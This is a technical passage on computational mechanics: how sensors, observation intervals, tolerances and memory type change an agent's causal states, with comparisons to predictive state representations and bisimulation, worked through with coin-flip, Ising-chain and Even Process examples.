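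The claim that almost every basis has this effect rests partly on a conjecture. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield prove that, for almost every source and basis, the outcomes do not determine the next hidden state. The outcomes can determine it only if each hidden state leads to at most two others and, where it leads to two, the source emits perfectly distinguishable qubits on the way to them and the experimenter measures in the matching basis. The step from this ambiguity to infinitely many causal states is a conjecture, which they trace to a 1957 paper by David Blackwell. They have found no exception among measured qubit sources but have no general proof.

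A measurement with more outcomes can make the record easier to model. One measurement for distinguishing two kinds of qubit has two outcomes that identify the qubit without error and a third that is inconclusive. When it is applied to a simple two-state source, the record has countably many causal states and finite statistical complexity, because the observer learns exactly which hidden state the source is in from every conclusive outcome.

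### When the ranking depends on the memory

Statistical complexity measures classical memory. An agent with quantum memory can often manage with less, and this can reverse which of two processes needs more memory. Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2018) demonstrate this in *The Ambiguity of Simplicity* with the Ising chain, a standard model of a magnet as a row of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. An observer reading the spins from left to right needs only the latest spin to predict the next, so there are two causal states at any finite temperature above zero.

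The quantum version stores each causal state as a quantum state. If two causal states give similar forecasts, their quantum states overlap and take less memory to store. As the temperature rises, the spins become more random. The two causal states become about equally common, so the classical memory rises towards 1 bit. Their forecasts also become more alike, so the quantum memory eventually falls towards zero. In units where the coupling between neighboring spins is 1, and with an external field of 0.3, the quantum memory peaks at a temperature of about 1.63.

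| Temperature | Classical memory (bits) | Quantum memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

These values follow from their formulas. The colder chain is simpler for an agent with classical memory, and the hotter chain is simpler for one with quantum memory. Both agents get the same readings and make the same forecasts, so the difference comes from the type of memory, not from the sensor or what is being predicted.

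Ghafari Jouneghani, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Observing the ambiguity of simplicity via quantum simulations*, tested an earlier version of the argument with photons. They stored the causal state in the polarization of one photon, made that photon interact with a second, and measured one of the outputs to produce the next spin. Because the apparatus was imperfect, the stored state could have drifted over repeated steps, so they used states that the apparatus left nearly unchanged. They simulated chains at temperatures from 0.75 to 14 and ran a classical version on the same equipment. The classical memory rose with temperature, while the quantum memory peaked and then fell, as predicted. They ran the simulation one step at a time and calculated the memory from the states and statistics they measured.

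Aghamohammadi and colleagues also prove that if a quantum encoding saves memory for even one process, some pairs of processes must reverse in rank. The proof uses the fact that, for any amount of memory, some process needs exactly that amount in both classical and quantum form. Suppose process A needs 0.9 bits of classical memory but only 0.3 bits of quantum memory. Some process B needs 0.6 bits of either, so B is simpler classically and A is simpler quantum mechanically. The argument holds for any quantum encoding that saves memory, so a better encoding could change which pairs reverse but could not remove every reversal.

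Q and the coarser sensor G are such a pair. Q's two causal states never lead to the same next reading, so their quantum versions cannot overlap, and storing them still takes 1 bit. Most of G's causal states give nearly identical forecasts, and the same quantum construction stores all of them in about 0.4 bits. G therefore needs less than half as much quantum memory as Q, although it needs more than three times as much classical memory. No better encoding could restore the classical order, because any memory that predicts Q's readings perfectly must hold at least the 1 bit that their past and future share.

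## Do predictive state representations and bisimulation depend on the sensor in the same way?

Most of the agents so far have only watched, but an agent that acts needs a state that predicts what would follow from each action it could take. Researchers in reinforcement learning describe such a state with a predictive state representation (PSR). Bisimulation, from computer science, is another way to decide which states count as the same. Both are closely related to causal states, but when a sensor merges readings, the dimension of a PSR never rises and the coarsest bisimulation never gets finer, while the number of causal states can grow without limit.

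### Causal states for agents that act

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, define an agent's interface as the probabilities of all outcome sequences, given each sequence of actions:

Pr(y₁, …, yₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) for every length t.

Later actions cannot affect earlier outcomes. The interface covers every action the agent could take, so it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. If two worlds have the same interface, the agent cannot tell them apart by any experiment available to it.

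Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended causal states to this setting. A history now contains actions as well as outcomes, and two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

Pr(future outcomes | h, future actions) = Pr(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for every sequence of future actions and outcomes. The classes of equivalent histories, with the probabilities of moving between them, make up the ε-transducer. If the agent has only one possible action, this is the ε-machine again.

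In an example from Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the new top card is red or black. The deck has about 6.2 billion arrangements, but the robot can't distinguish two with the same order of colors. The causal state has to include the order of the colors, because after one pass through the deck the cards come round again in the same order. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri suggest that the robot needs to remember only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, but that is enough only for the first pass. If six of the cards are red, there are 1,716 possible orders. After its first look at a card, the robot can be in any of 3,430 causal states. It knows the whole order in 1,716 of them and only part of it in the rest.

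### Predictive state representations

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposed describing an agent's state by its predictions for tests it could carry out. A test is a sequence of actions and outcomes, such as "wait and read 1, then wait and read 0". The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those outcomes if the agent takes those actions.

In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) arrange all the predictions in an infinite matrix, with a row for each history and a column for each test. The rank of the matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, is the dimension of the system. If the rank is k, the tests for any k linearly independent columns can be used as core tests. Every other column is a weighted sum of these columns, with the same weights for every history. The k predictions for the core tests therefore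 determine all the others and are the agent's state.

The agent updates this state with conditional probabilities. After action a and outcome o, the new prediction for a core test q is

Pr(q | h, a, o) = Pr(a, o, then q | h) / Pr(a, o | h).

The numerator and denominator are both predictions for tests, so the agent can compute each as a weighted sum of its old core predictions.

Two histories have the same PSR state exactly when their rows are identical, which is also the condition for sharing a causal state. The two constructions therefore group histories in the same way, but they measure size differently. The number of causal states is the number of distinct rows, whereas the dimension of a PSR is the number of linearly independent rows. Singh and colleagues point out that a matrix of finite rank can have infinitely many distinct rows.

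Sensor G from the coin-flip example is such a case. It reports 1 if the last two flips were both 1, and it has infinitely many causal states, one for each value that the agent's belief p can take. Here p is the probability that the latest flip was 1. For any test t,

Pr(t | h) = p Pr(t | latest flip was 1) + (1 − p) Pr(t | latest flip was 0).

Every row of the matrix is thus a mixture of the same two rows, so the rank is at most 2. These two rows differ because the next reading can be 1 after a flip of 1 but not after a flip of 0, so the rank is exactly 2.

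The core tests can be "the next reading is 1" and "the next reading is 0", with probabilities q and 1 − q. To update after a reading of 0, the agent needs the probability of a 0 followed by a 1, which is

Pr(0 then 1 | h) = ¼ Pr(0 | h) − ¼ Pr(1 | h).

Dividing by Pr(0 | h) gives the new value

q′ = (1 − 2q) / (4(1 − q)).

After a reading of 1, q is 1/2. From there, repeated 0s give the same series of forecasts as G's causal states.

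The same argument works for any system with hidden states. Singh and colleagues prove that a model with k hidden states never has a dimension above k, since every row is a mixture of k rows. The converse is false, and they cite a process that Herbert Jaeger constructed in 1998, which has dimension 3 but cannot be generated by any model with finitely many hidden states. PSRs can describe such a process because their weights can be negative, like the −¼ above, while the probabilities in a hidden-state model cannot.

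A low dimension doesn't mean that the agent needs little memory. G's state is a single number, because the two core predictions add up to 1, but that number has infinitely many possible values. An agent needs 3.59 bits on average to record which value it has reached. The dimension also depends on the agent computing its predictions linearly. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits in which the agent sees only one bit and can rotate the ring either way or flip the visible bit. A linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core tests for this system, but k + 1 are enough if the agent can combine their predictions nonlinearly.

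### Bisimulation and partition refinement

Bisimulation groups the states of a system instead of the agent's histories. An equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if, for any two equivalent states s and s′,

Pr(outcome o and next state in C | s, a) = Pr(outcome o and next state in C | s′, a)

for every action a, every outcome o and every class C of the relation. The outcome and the next class have to appear together. Suppose that two states both give 0 or 1 with equal probability and both lead to class A or class B with equal probability. If 0 always goes with A from the first state and with B from the second, an agent that sees the outcome should expect different futures from the two states.

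A system can have many bisimulations, including the trivial one that puts each state in its own class. Partition refinement finds the coarsest one. It starts by grouping states into blocks that give the same outcome probabilities under every action. It then splits any block whose states differ, under some action, in their probability of giving a particular outcome and moving to a particular block. It repeats this until no block needs splitting, which must happen if the system has finitely many states.

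The result is the coarsest bisimulation because the procedure never separates two states that some bisimulation puts together. Suppose that, at some round, every block is a union of classes of that bisimulation. Two states in the same class have the same probability of each outcome and next class, so they also have the same probability of each outcome and next block. They therefore stay together in the next round.

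The tide with four phases needs two rounds if the gauge reports the level after each step. The first round groups "above and rising" with "below and rising", because the next reading is "above" from both, and groups the two falling phases because the next reading is "below" from both. The second round separates "above and rising" from "below and rising", because the first leads to a falling phase and the second to a rising one. It separates the two falling phases for the same reason.

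Now give the agents in the two-bit world three actions: wait, toggle x and toggle y. After each action, the bits flip at random as before and the sensor reports the result. For the x-sensor, the probability that the next reading is 1 is as follows:

| Present microstate | Wait | Toggle x | Toggle y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 or 01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 or 11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first round therefore produces the blocks {00, 01} and {10, 11}. Each reading shows which block the system has moved to, so states in the same block also give the same prediction for the next block, and the procedure stops.

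The columns for "wait" and "toggle y" are identical. For the x-agent, toggling y is the same as doing nothing, and no experiment could distinguish a button that toggles y from one that is disconnected. (Whether the x-agent could still care about the effect is a question about its preferences.) With the y-sensor, the blocks are {00, 10} and {01, 11}, and toggling x is the action that does nothing. The sensor for z = x XOR y merges a different pair of actions:

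| Sensor | Classes of the coarsest bisimulation | Actions that are the same for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| x | {00, 01}, {10, 11} | wait and toggle y |
| y | {00, 10}, {01, 11} | wait and toggle x |
| z | {00, 11}, {01, 10} | toggle x and toggle y |
| pooled | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | none |

Acting on the world does not help these agents sense more of it. The x-agent can toggle y, but none of its actions makes its readings depend on y. In the ring of k bits, the agent can rotate any hidden bit into view, so the coarsest bisimulation keeps all 2ᵏ arrangements apart even though the sensor shows only one bit. If the agent can only flip the visible bit, not rotate the ring, two classes remain, so the grouping depends on the agent's actions as well as its sensor.

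### What merging readings does

Suppose a coarse sensor merges some readings of a fine one, while the system and the actions stay the same. Any bisimulation for the fine readings is also a bisimulation for the merged ones. If two states have the same probability for every combination of fine reading and next class, they also have the same probabilities for the merged readings, because those are sums of the fine ones. The coarsest bisimulation for the merged readings is therefore at least as coarse as the coarsest one for the fine readings.

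For a PSR, multiplying each row of the matrix by the probability of its history, given the actions in it, turns each entry into the probability of a history followed by a test, without changing the rank. Each coarse history or test corresponds to a set of fine ones, so merging readings adds rows to rows and columns to columns. These sums can't produce a new independent row or column, so the dimension can fall or stay the same but can't rise.

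The causal states have no such limit. The table compares the three measures for the sensors from earlier sections, with agents that observe but don't act. For the coin flips, bisimulation requires choosing an underlying state, and the table uses the latest flip.

| World | Sensor | Causal states | PSR dimension | Classes of the coarsest bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Q (last two flips) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
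| Coin flips | F (latest flip) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flips | top–bottom (flip before the latest) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coin flips | G (whether both were 1) | infinitely many | 2 | 2 |
| Two bits | pooled | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two bits | x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two bits | x AND y | infinitely many | 4 | 4 |

Bisimulation behaves so simply because it compares what would happen from each underlying state, as if the agent had been told which one the system was in. A blurrier sensor leaves fewer differences by which to separate those states. Causal states, however, come from histories, and a blurrier sensor can keep leading the agent to new beliefs about the underlying state, as G does. The resulting forecasts are all mixtures of the forecasts from the underlying states, so they add rows to the PSR matrix without raising its rank.

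The top–bottom sensor shows that bisimulation can also keep a distinction the agent can never use. The sensor's next reading is the flip that is now the latest, so the two underlying states lead to different readings and bisimulation separates them. But earlier readings contain no information about that flip, so the agent has only one causal state.

The dimension can also stay the same when most of a sensor's output is removed. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) gives the example of a ball that moves back and forth along a strip of 10 pixels. The ball has 18 possible combinations of position and direction. With a sensor that shows only three neighboring pixels, the dimension is still 18, because the agent has to predict when the ball will come back into view.

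Talvitie and Singh solve this by using readings as inputs without predicting them all. If the agent sees the three pixels but only has to predict whether the ball will be in the middle one at the next step, a model with three states is enough, however long the strip is. They make the same point with Three Card Monte, in which a dealer shows the player an ace, turns the cards over and keeps swapping them. A model that predicts everything the player sees must predict the dealer's choices, which could be arbitrarily complicated, but one that only uses the swaps to track the ace has three states. Reducing what an agent has to predict can therefore simplify its state much more than reducing what it observes.

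### Bisimulation on histories

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, connect bisimulation with causal states by treating each history as a state of a very large system, where each new action and observation extends the history. They prove that two histories in the same causal state are bisimilar, and describe the causal states as the coarsest such grouping. The theorem applies to histories, not to the environment's hidden states. For sensor G, the coarsest bisimulation has infinitely many classes on histories but only two on hidden states.

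This is why the argument about merged readings doesn't apply to causal states. The argument holds only if the set of states is the same before and after the merger, but merging readings also changes the histories. The argument does apply if the agent keeps Q's full histories and merges only the readings it has to predict. Q's two causal states are then enough to forecast G's readings.

Zhang and colleagues treat reward as one more output by including it in the observation, and they prove that an optimal policy based on the causal states is then also optimal for an agent that uses its whole history. (An ordinary PSR models only observations, and *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that adding approximate rewards afterwards can lead to different policies from the optimal ones.)

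Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri prove more generally that the coarsest bisimulation of any predictive world model is the ε-transducer, apart from the labels. They call a model predictive if its present state gives no information about future outcomes beyond what the history gives. An agent's full history is a predictive model, and so is its belief about a hidden state. The hidden flip is not a predictive model for sensor G, because knowing the flip would let an agent predict G's readings better than the history allows.

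In a predictive model, each state gives the same forecast as the histories that lead to it. The current forecast, the agent's action and the outcome together determine the next forecast. Two states with the same forecast therefore give each outcome the same probability and then lead to states that again share a forecast, so they are bisimilar. States with different forecasts can't be bisimilar. The bisimulation classes thus correspond one to one with the distinct forecasts, which are the causal states.

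Bisimulation may not fully reduce a model that isn't predictive. Suppose somebody picks a coin at random at each step, from a fair coin, a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, and tosses it. If the underlying state is the coin about to be tossed, the three states give different probabilities for the next result, so bisimulation can't merge them. But the fair coin behaves like an even mixture of the other two, so a model without it could produce the same record, as could a model with only the fair coin. Bisimulation removes duplicate states, but it can't remove a state whose forecast is a mixture of others. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri show that linear methods can remove such states if the model may use negative "probabilities". Nobody can then simulate the model by drawing its states at random, since a state can't occur with a negative probability.

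The theorem about predictive models implies that two agents with the same interface can translate their states into each other's, however differently they model the world, if both models are predictive and exactly right. Wentworth and Lorell could only give a weaker guarantee for agents that just make the same predictions, because those agents' latents could contain information that the past doesn't.

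However, this uniqueness holds only for a fixed interface, so agents with different sensors or actions may arrive at different states. In the two-bit world, the x-agent and the y-agent have the same three buttons, and every predictive model that either agent could build reduces to two causal states. But the x-agent's states are about x and the y-agent's are about y, and the theorem doesn't provide a translation between them.

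## How the time between observations changes the state

Two agents with the same sensor can have different predictive states if one reads it less often. The slower agent has less information, and its state is sometimes simpler, but skipping readings can also turn two causal states into infinitely many.

### When skipping readings shrinks the state

Sensor Q from the baker's map reports the last two of a series of fair coin flips. An agent that reads it at every step has to remember the flip that each reading shares with the next. An agent that reads it at every second step sees flips 1 and 2, then flips 3 and 4, and so on. These pairs don't overlap, so the readings are independent, and Q's two causal states become one. For the same reason, sensor G goes from infinitely many causal states to one.

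Q's slower agent still sees every flip, so its record contains as much information as before. The agent needs no memory because its readings don't overlap.

For sensors like Q, whose readings form a Markov chain, reading less often can never add states. Let W be the table of transition probabilities, with one row for each present reading. *Identifying Probability Localization Dynamics via Structured Stochastic Liftings* (2026) notes that an agent that reads such a chain every α steps sees another Markov chain, with the table W^α. If two readings have identical rows in W, they lead to the same probabilities after one step and therefore after any number of steps, so their rows in W^α are identical too. Readings that share a causal state still share one when the agent reads less often, and others may join them.

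### When skipping readings enlarges the state

That argument fails when the readings are not a Markov chain, as in the Even Process, the earlier machine with a work light. Its two causal states are A (free to start a job) and B (halfway through one). From A, it emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and goes to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it emits 1 and returns to A.

An agent that reads every step can tell A from B by whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s since the last 0. No fixed number of recent readings is enough, because a run of 1s can be any length. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* points out that, for this reason, no finite-order Markov chain can generate the process.

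Now suppose the agent sees only every second reading. The possible pairs of steps are:

| Start | Unseen reading | Seen reading | End | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | A | 1/4 |
| A | 0 | 1 | B | 1/4 |
| A | 1 | 1 | A | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | A | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | B | 1/2 |

From A, a seen reading of 1 can leave the machine in either state, so the agent can lose track of it. Let a be the probability that the machine is in A. The chance that the next seen reading is 0 is

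a/4 + (1 − a)/2 = (2 − a)/4.

If the reading is 1 instead, Bayes' rule gives

a′ = (a/2) / [(2 + a)/4] = 2a/(2 + a), or 1/a′ = 1/a + 1/2.

A reading of 0 sets a to 1. Each later 1 adds 1/2 to 1/a, so after n readings of 1 the value of a is 2/(n + 2), and the chance of a 0 is

(n + 1) / (2(n + 2)).

| Readings of 1 since the last 0 (n) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next reading is 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 | 5/12 | 3/7 |
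| Long-run probability of the state | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 5/48 | 1/16 | 7/192 |

The chances keep rising towards 1/2, so there are infinitely many causal states. A longer run of 1s makes it more likely that each reading was taken when the machine was halfway through a job.

The slower agent's memory also contains much less information about the future. Observed at every step, the Even Process has a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, and Barnett and Crutchfield report that all of it is information about the future. When the process is observed only at every second step, the complexity is 2.53 bits, but the past carries only about 0.02 bits of information about the future.

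The missing readings cause this, not the longer wait. If the agent looked every second step but received both readings each time, it could still follow the machine exactly and would need only two causal states. Skipping readings is therefore another case of merging, in which the agent can't distinguish pairs that have the same second reading.

The size of the state also need not change steadily with the interval. The four-phase tide gauge has four causal states when read at every step. Read at every second step, it alternates between "above" and "below" and has two states, but at every third step it has four again. The record at every third step has the same pattern as the record at every step (two readings of "above", then two of "below"), but the phases occur in reverse order. An agent that reads every step can infer from "below" followed by "above" that the water is rising, while an agent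 that reads every third step can infer that it is falling. The two agents have identical ε-machines, but if they matched states that give the same forecast, they would disagree about the direction of the tide.

### States that fade

For Q, two steps are enough to remove every connection between readings. More often, the connection weakens without disappearing. If a bit flips with probability f at each step, the chance that it has the same value k steps later is

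[1 + (1 − 2f)^k] / 2.

In the two-bit world, the correlation between readings k steps apart, (1 − 2f)^k, is 0.8^k for x and 0.4^k for y. The agent's two forecasts differ by the same amount. At k = 10, this is about 0.107 for x and 0.0001 for y. After a reading of 1, the x-agent therefore gives a probability of 0.554 that the next reading is 1, and the y-agent gives 0.50005.

Under the exact definition of a causal state, each agent still has two states, because the forecasts are not quite equal. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017) describes the resulting jump in the statistical complexity of such a chain, which is one bit for any flip probability other than 1/2 and zero at exactly 1/2. The y-agent thus stores 1 bit to gain about eight billionths of a bit about its future. It would need about 90 million readings for the correlation to be as large as the standard error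 of its estimate.

A machine that only has to generate the readings needs far less memory. The same paper discusses a three-state model by Löhr that usually tosses a coin to choose the next reading but occasionally repeats the last one. If y is read every ten steps, the model would repeat about once in 10,000 readings, and its states would have an entropy of 0.0016 bits. But a forecaster can't use this model to save memory, because the readings don't show when it is about to repeat.

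A practical observer therefore needs a tolerance. Suppose an agent with the pooled sensor merges two states if no event in the future differs in probability by more than 0.01 between them:

| Steps between readings | Difference due to x | Difference due to y | States the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | four |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.0102 | four |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.0001 | two, for x = 0 and x = 1 |
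| 25 | 0.004 | 10⁻¹⁰ | one |

At intervals of 6 to 20 steps, this agent's sensor still reports both bits, but its states track only the slower variable, x, and are the same as the x-agent's.

### What a tolerance does to uniqueness

The groups in the table are well separated, but a tolerance can also allow more than one grouping, because being nearly equal is not transitive. For the Even Process read at every second step, suppose two states count as alike if their chances of a 0 differ by at most 0.1. The state n = 1, with a chance of 1/3, is then close enough to both n = 0 (1/4) and n = 2 (3/8), but those two are too far apart to share a group. The agent can use either {0, 1}, {2} and {3 or more}, or {0}, {1, 2} and {3 or more}. Both groupings have three states and meet the tolerance.

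Both groupings also prevent an agent from updating its state one reading at a time. An agent that remembers only that n is 0 or 1 can't tell, after another reading of 1, whether to move to the next group. To make these updates, it needs the four groups {0}, {1}, {2} and {3 or more}. No other four groups would work, so in this example requiring a workable update makes the grouping unique again.

Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, change the transition probabilities out of each state by at most ε in total, then find the exact coarsest bisimulation of the altered system. The result always has a consistent update rule, but different alterations can give different results. Partition refinement finds the exact coarsest bisimulation efficiently, but deciding whether some alteration leaves exactly k states is NP-complete, even when k is fixed at 5, so probably no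 efficient method exists.

Merging states because they look alike can introduce a large error. In one of Kiefer and Tang's examples, a state is within ε of each of two others. Merging it with one requires a change of only ε, but merging it with the other requires at least 1/4 + ε, however small ε is. Their algorithms merge states more cautiously and track the accumulated error. In several tests on slightly perturbed systems, the algorithms recovered the groups of the unperturbed system.

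*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of adding a tolerance to bisimulation and finds a general trade-off. Some definitions only identify which pairs of states are close, without dividing the states into groups. Others require groups, but then there may be no coarsest grouping. In the exact theory, a coarsest grouping exists because combining all the bisimulations of a system gives another bisimulation. With a tolerance, the combination may no longer meet the definition.

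Another approach is to penalize memory. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) looks for states that best balance the information they store about the past against the information they provide about the future. As the penalty shrinks, the best model has more states, and in the limit of no penalty they are the causal states. A companion paper, *Structure or Noise?* (2007), applies this method to a source with infinitely many causal states, for which six states are practically enough. Three states, with 1.43 bits of memory, lose 2% of the predictive information, and two states, with 0.81 bits, lose 9%.

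These results qualify Shalizi and Moore's claim that the observer has no further choice once the sensor is fixed. The observer also chooses the interval and the tolerance, though both can be treated as parts of the question the observer asks. Two equally good groupings are a bigger problem for the claim, because the dynamics don't determine which one to use even when the question is fully specified.

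### Gases and glass

In their argon example, Shalizi and Moore use a time step of a millisecond for the internal energy and a nanosecond for the microstate. The internal energy has an entropy rate of 4.4 bits per reading, so 28.9 of the 33.3 bits that the agent stores are information about the future, which gives a predictive efficiency of 0.87. For the microstate, half of the 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits are information about the future, so the efficiency is 0.5.

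They acknowledge that the comparison puts the energy at a disadvantage, because it has to be predicted a million times further ahead. With nanosecond steps the energy's efficiency would be close to 1, and with millisecond steps the microstate's would be close to 0. The energy has the higher efficiency at either interval, so the conclusion that it emerges from the microstate still holds. But the values 0.87 and 0.5 depend on the choice of time step as well as on the argon.

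With a long enough interval, even good macroscopic variables become useless for prediction. In Shalizi and Moore's example of a gas measured once a year, the molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that the old pressure and internal energy have no predictive value, and all histories belong to one causal state. Their argument relies on an unstated tolerance, since they refer to "reasonable precision" and to little or no effective prediction. As in the two-bit world, a very small correlation could survive the year, and the exact causal states would then remain distinct.

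Very slow variables can also drop out of the state, because they don't change during the observation. In a spin glass, the time needed to escape from a local energy minimum grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. Shalizi and Moore treat a barrier as infinitely high if the material is very unlikely to cross it in the time available. The observer can then ignore the minima beyond it, but an observer with much more time would have to include them.

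Ordinary glass is brittle under brief stresses and effectively liquid under very long ones. In a Penn State article, the glass researcher John Mauro explains that glass has a liquid-like atomic structure but responds as a solid because its atoms can hardly rearrange on the time scale of an experiment. Gulbiten et al. (2017), in *Glass Viscosity Calculations Definitively Debunk The Myth Of Observable Flow*, calculate that the glass of a medieval window at room temperature would flow by at most about a nanometer in a billion years. Anyone predicting the window's shape on human time scales can therefore leave flow out of the state.

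### Finer and finer time steps

If the state stopped changing once the interval between observations was short enough, there would be no need to choose a particular interval. In *Time Resolution Dependence of Information Measures for Spiking Neurons*, Marzen, DeWeese and Crutchfield (2015) examined what happens as the interval shrinks for neurons, whose output is a series of brief electrical spikes. Researchers usually divide time into bins of width Δt and count the spikes in each. Narrower bins record the same spikes but show more precisely when they occurred.

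In the simplest models, the intervals between spikes are independent, so the only thing worth remembering is the time since the last spike. Suppose a neuron can't fire for a period T after each spike and then fires at a constant average rate. During the period T, the agent has to count bins, and afterwards a single state is enough. For small Δt,

Cμ ≈ P log₂(1/Δt) + constant,

where P is the share of time the neuron spends in the period T. If the neuron can't fire for 2 milliseconds and then waits another 8 on average, P is 0.2, and each halving of the bin width adds 0.2 bits of memory. For most other neurons the chance of a spike never settles down, and each halving adds a full bit. The memory therefore grows without limit, although the information that the past carries about the future usually approaches a finite value. A perfectly regular neuron is an exception, because a finer clock lets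 the agent predict the time of the next spike more precisely, and both quantities grow together.

Wide bins blur the time of the last spike, so the counts between earlier spikes can help locate it within its bin. Marzen and colleagues ignore this effect in their numerical examples and note that their figures for wide bins will usually understate the true complexity.

They draw a more positive conclusion from how the quantities change with Δt. The rate at which the memory grows doesn't depend on the bin width, and it carries information about how the neuron fires. They also compared three standard models in which the neuron's voltage follows different equations. After they removed the part of the complexity that grows with resolution, the rest depended almost entirely on how irregular the intervals between spikes were, and hardly at all on the model. Observers who record spikes at different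 time resolutions can therefore agree on these properties. An observer of the neuron's voltage would find different growth rates, and the information about the future would also grow without limit.

Later work removes the bins. Marzen and Crutchfield (2020), in *Inference, Prediction, and Entropy-Rate Estimation of Continuous-time, Discrete-event Processes*, treat a record as a list of events and their exact durations, such as an animal's periods of eating, sleeping and roaming. They prove that causal states are still the minimal summary for prediction in a broad class of such processes. Each state includes the time since the last event, which can take any positive value, so storing it exactly would take infinitely many bits. *Structure and Randomness of Continuous-Time Discrete-Event Processes* (2017) uses the continuous version of entropy to give a finite formula for the statistical complexity,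 but the result can be smaller than the excess entropy.

The memory becomes infinite because it must keep moments distinct even when their forecasts are almost the same. A quantum memory can store such moments as overlapping states. *Superior memory efficiency of quantum devices* (2017) finds that, as the time steps shrink, the classical memory for its example processes diverges while the quantum memory approaches a finite value. An agent with classical memory can also keep its memory finite by rounding the time since the last event, but it must again choose a tolerance.

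## Can a better-informed agent reconstruct another agent's state?

The agent with the best sensor can't always work out other agents' predictive states from its own. The coin flips behind the baker's map provide an example. Sensor F reports the latest flip, and sensor G reports 1 if the last two flips were both 1 and 0 otherwise. Single readings of F and G give incomparable partitions, but F's full record determines everything G's agent sees, because F's agent can check each pair of successive flips. G's record doesn't determine F's, so F's agent is better informed. Even so, the minimal predictive state of F's agent contains no information about G.

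### What F's agent has to store

F's readings are fair coin tosses, so F's agent needs no memory to predict them. If it keeps only this minimal state, it always gives a probability of 1/4 that the next G-reading is 1, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.70 bits for G's agent. F's agent started with the better record, but it predicts G's readings worse than G's agent does because it discarded what it didn't need to predict F's readings.

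If it remembers the latest flip, its uncertainty falls to 0.50 bits, and no agent can do better. One bit of memory is therefore enough to predict both agents' readings.

The state of G's agent is the number n of 0-readings since G last gave a 1. Recording it takes more memory, 3.59 bits on average.

| What F's agent wants to do | What it has to store | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict its own readings | nothing | 0 |
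| Predict both agents' readings | the latest flip | 1 |
| Know G's present state | the count n | 3.59 |
| Know G's state and keep it up to date | n and the latest flip | 4.20 |

The last row is larger because F's agent also needs the latest flip to update n. When the next flip is 1, it makes G's reading 1 and restarts the count only if the latest flip was also 1. Storing the latest flip adds 0.60 bits rather than a full bit, because n already gives some information about it.

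*Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (Brodu and Crutchfield, 2021) defines causal states in a way that covers all these cases. X is whatever the agent has observed, and Y is whatever it wants to predict. In the table, X is always F's record and only Y changes. X can also combine records from several sensors, which suggests that pooling them might give one state that serves every purpose.

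### What a pooled state leaves out

The causal state of a pooled sensor gives the probability of every future sequence of pooled readings. Each agent's readings are part of that sequence, so the causal state predicts them as well as the whole pooled record does. But the pooled sensor's causal state need not determine the state of a less-informed agent.

Suppose the flips end in 1, 1, 0, 1. G's agent has seen a 1 and then two 0s, so it gives a probability of 1/4 that its next reading is 1. If the flips end in 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 instead, G's agent has seen four 0s since the last 1 and gives a probability of 1/5. An agent with the pooled sensor puts both histories in the same causal state, because the latest flip is 1 in both and the earlier flips make no difference to the future. G's agent counts 0s only because it can't see the latest flip, so an agent that can see it drops the count.

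In the two-bit world, by contrast, the x-sensor is computationally closed, so an agent in the pooled state 00 can tell that the x-agent is in its state for x = 0. When closure fails, the better-informed agent has to consult its full record or also keep the other agent's state in memory.

Predicting the world, predicting another agent's readings and knowing what that agent believes are therefore different tasks. Suppose G's agent sells a ticket that pays a dollar if its next reading is 1, and sets the price in dollars equal to the probability it assigns to that reading. F's agent can work out the ticket's value from the latest flip (50 cents after a 1, nothing after a 0), but it needs n to predict the price. If the prices appear in the pooled record, n helps to predict that record and becomes part of the pooled causal state. The limit thus applies to agents whose beliefs have no visible effects.

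As with the x-agent and the z-agent, the two agents assign different probabilities because they have different evidence, and neither is wrong. Out of 1,000 occasions on which n is 2, the latest flip was 1 on about 500. G's next reading is 1 on about 250 of those 500 and on none of the others. G's agent assigns a probability of 1/4 every time, which matches the overall frequency. F's agent assigns 1/2 when the latest flip was 1 and 0 otherwise, which matches the frequency in each case. F's probabilities are more useful, and G's agent should adopt them if it learns them, because F's record includes everything in G's.

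The distinction is useful for testing AI agents in simulated worlds, the setting that Rosas and colleagues study in *AI in a vat*. An operator can see the simulation's hidden states, but the agent may have no way to infer some of them. To find out what the agent can learn, the operator needs a model built from the agent's own actions and outcomes.

### What trained networks keep

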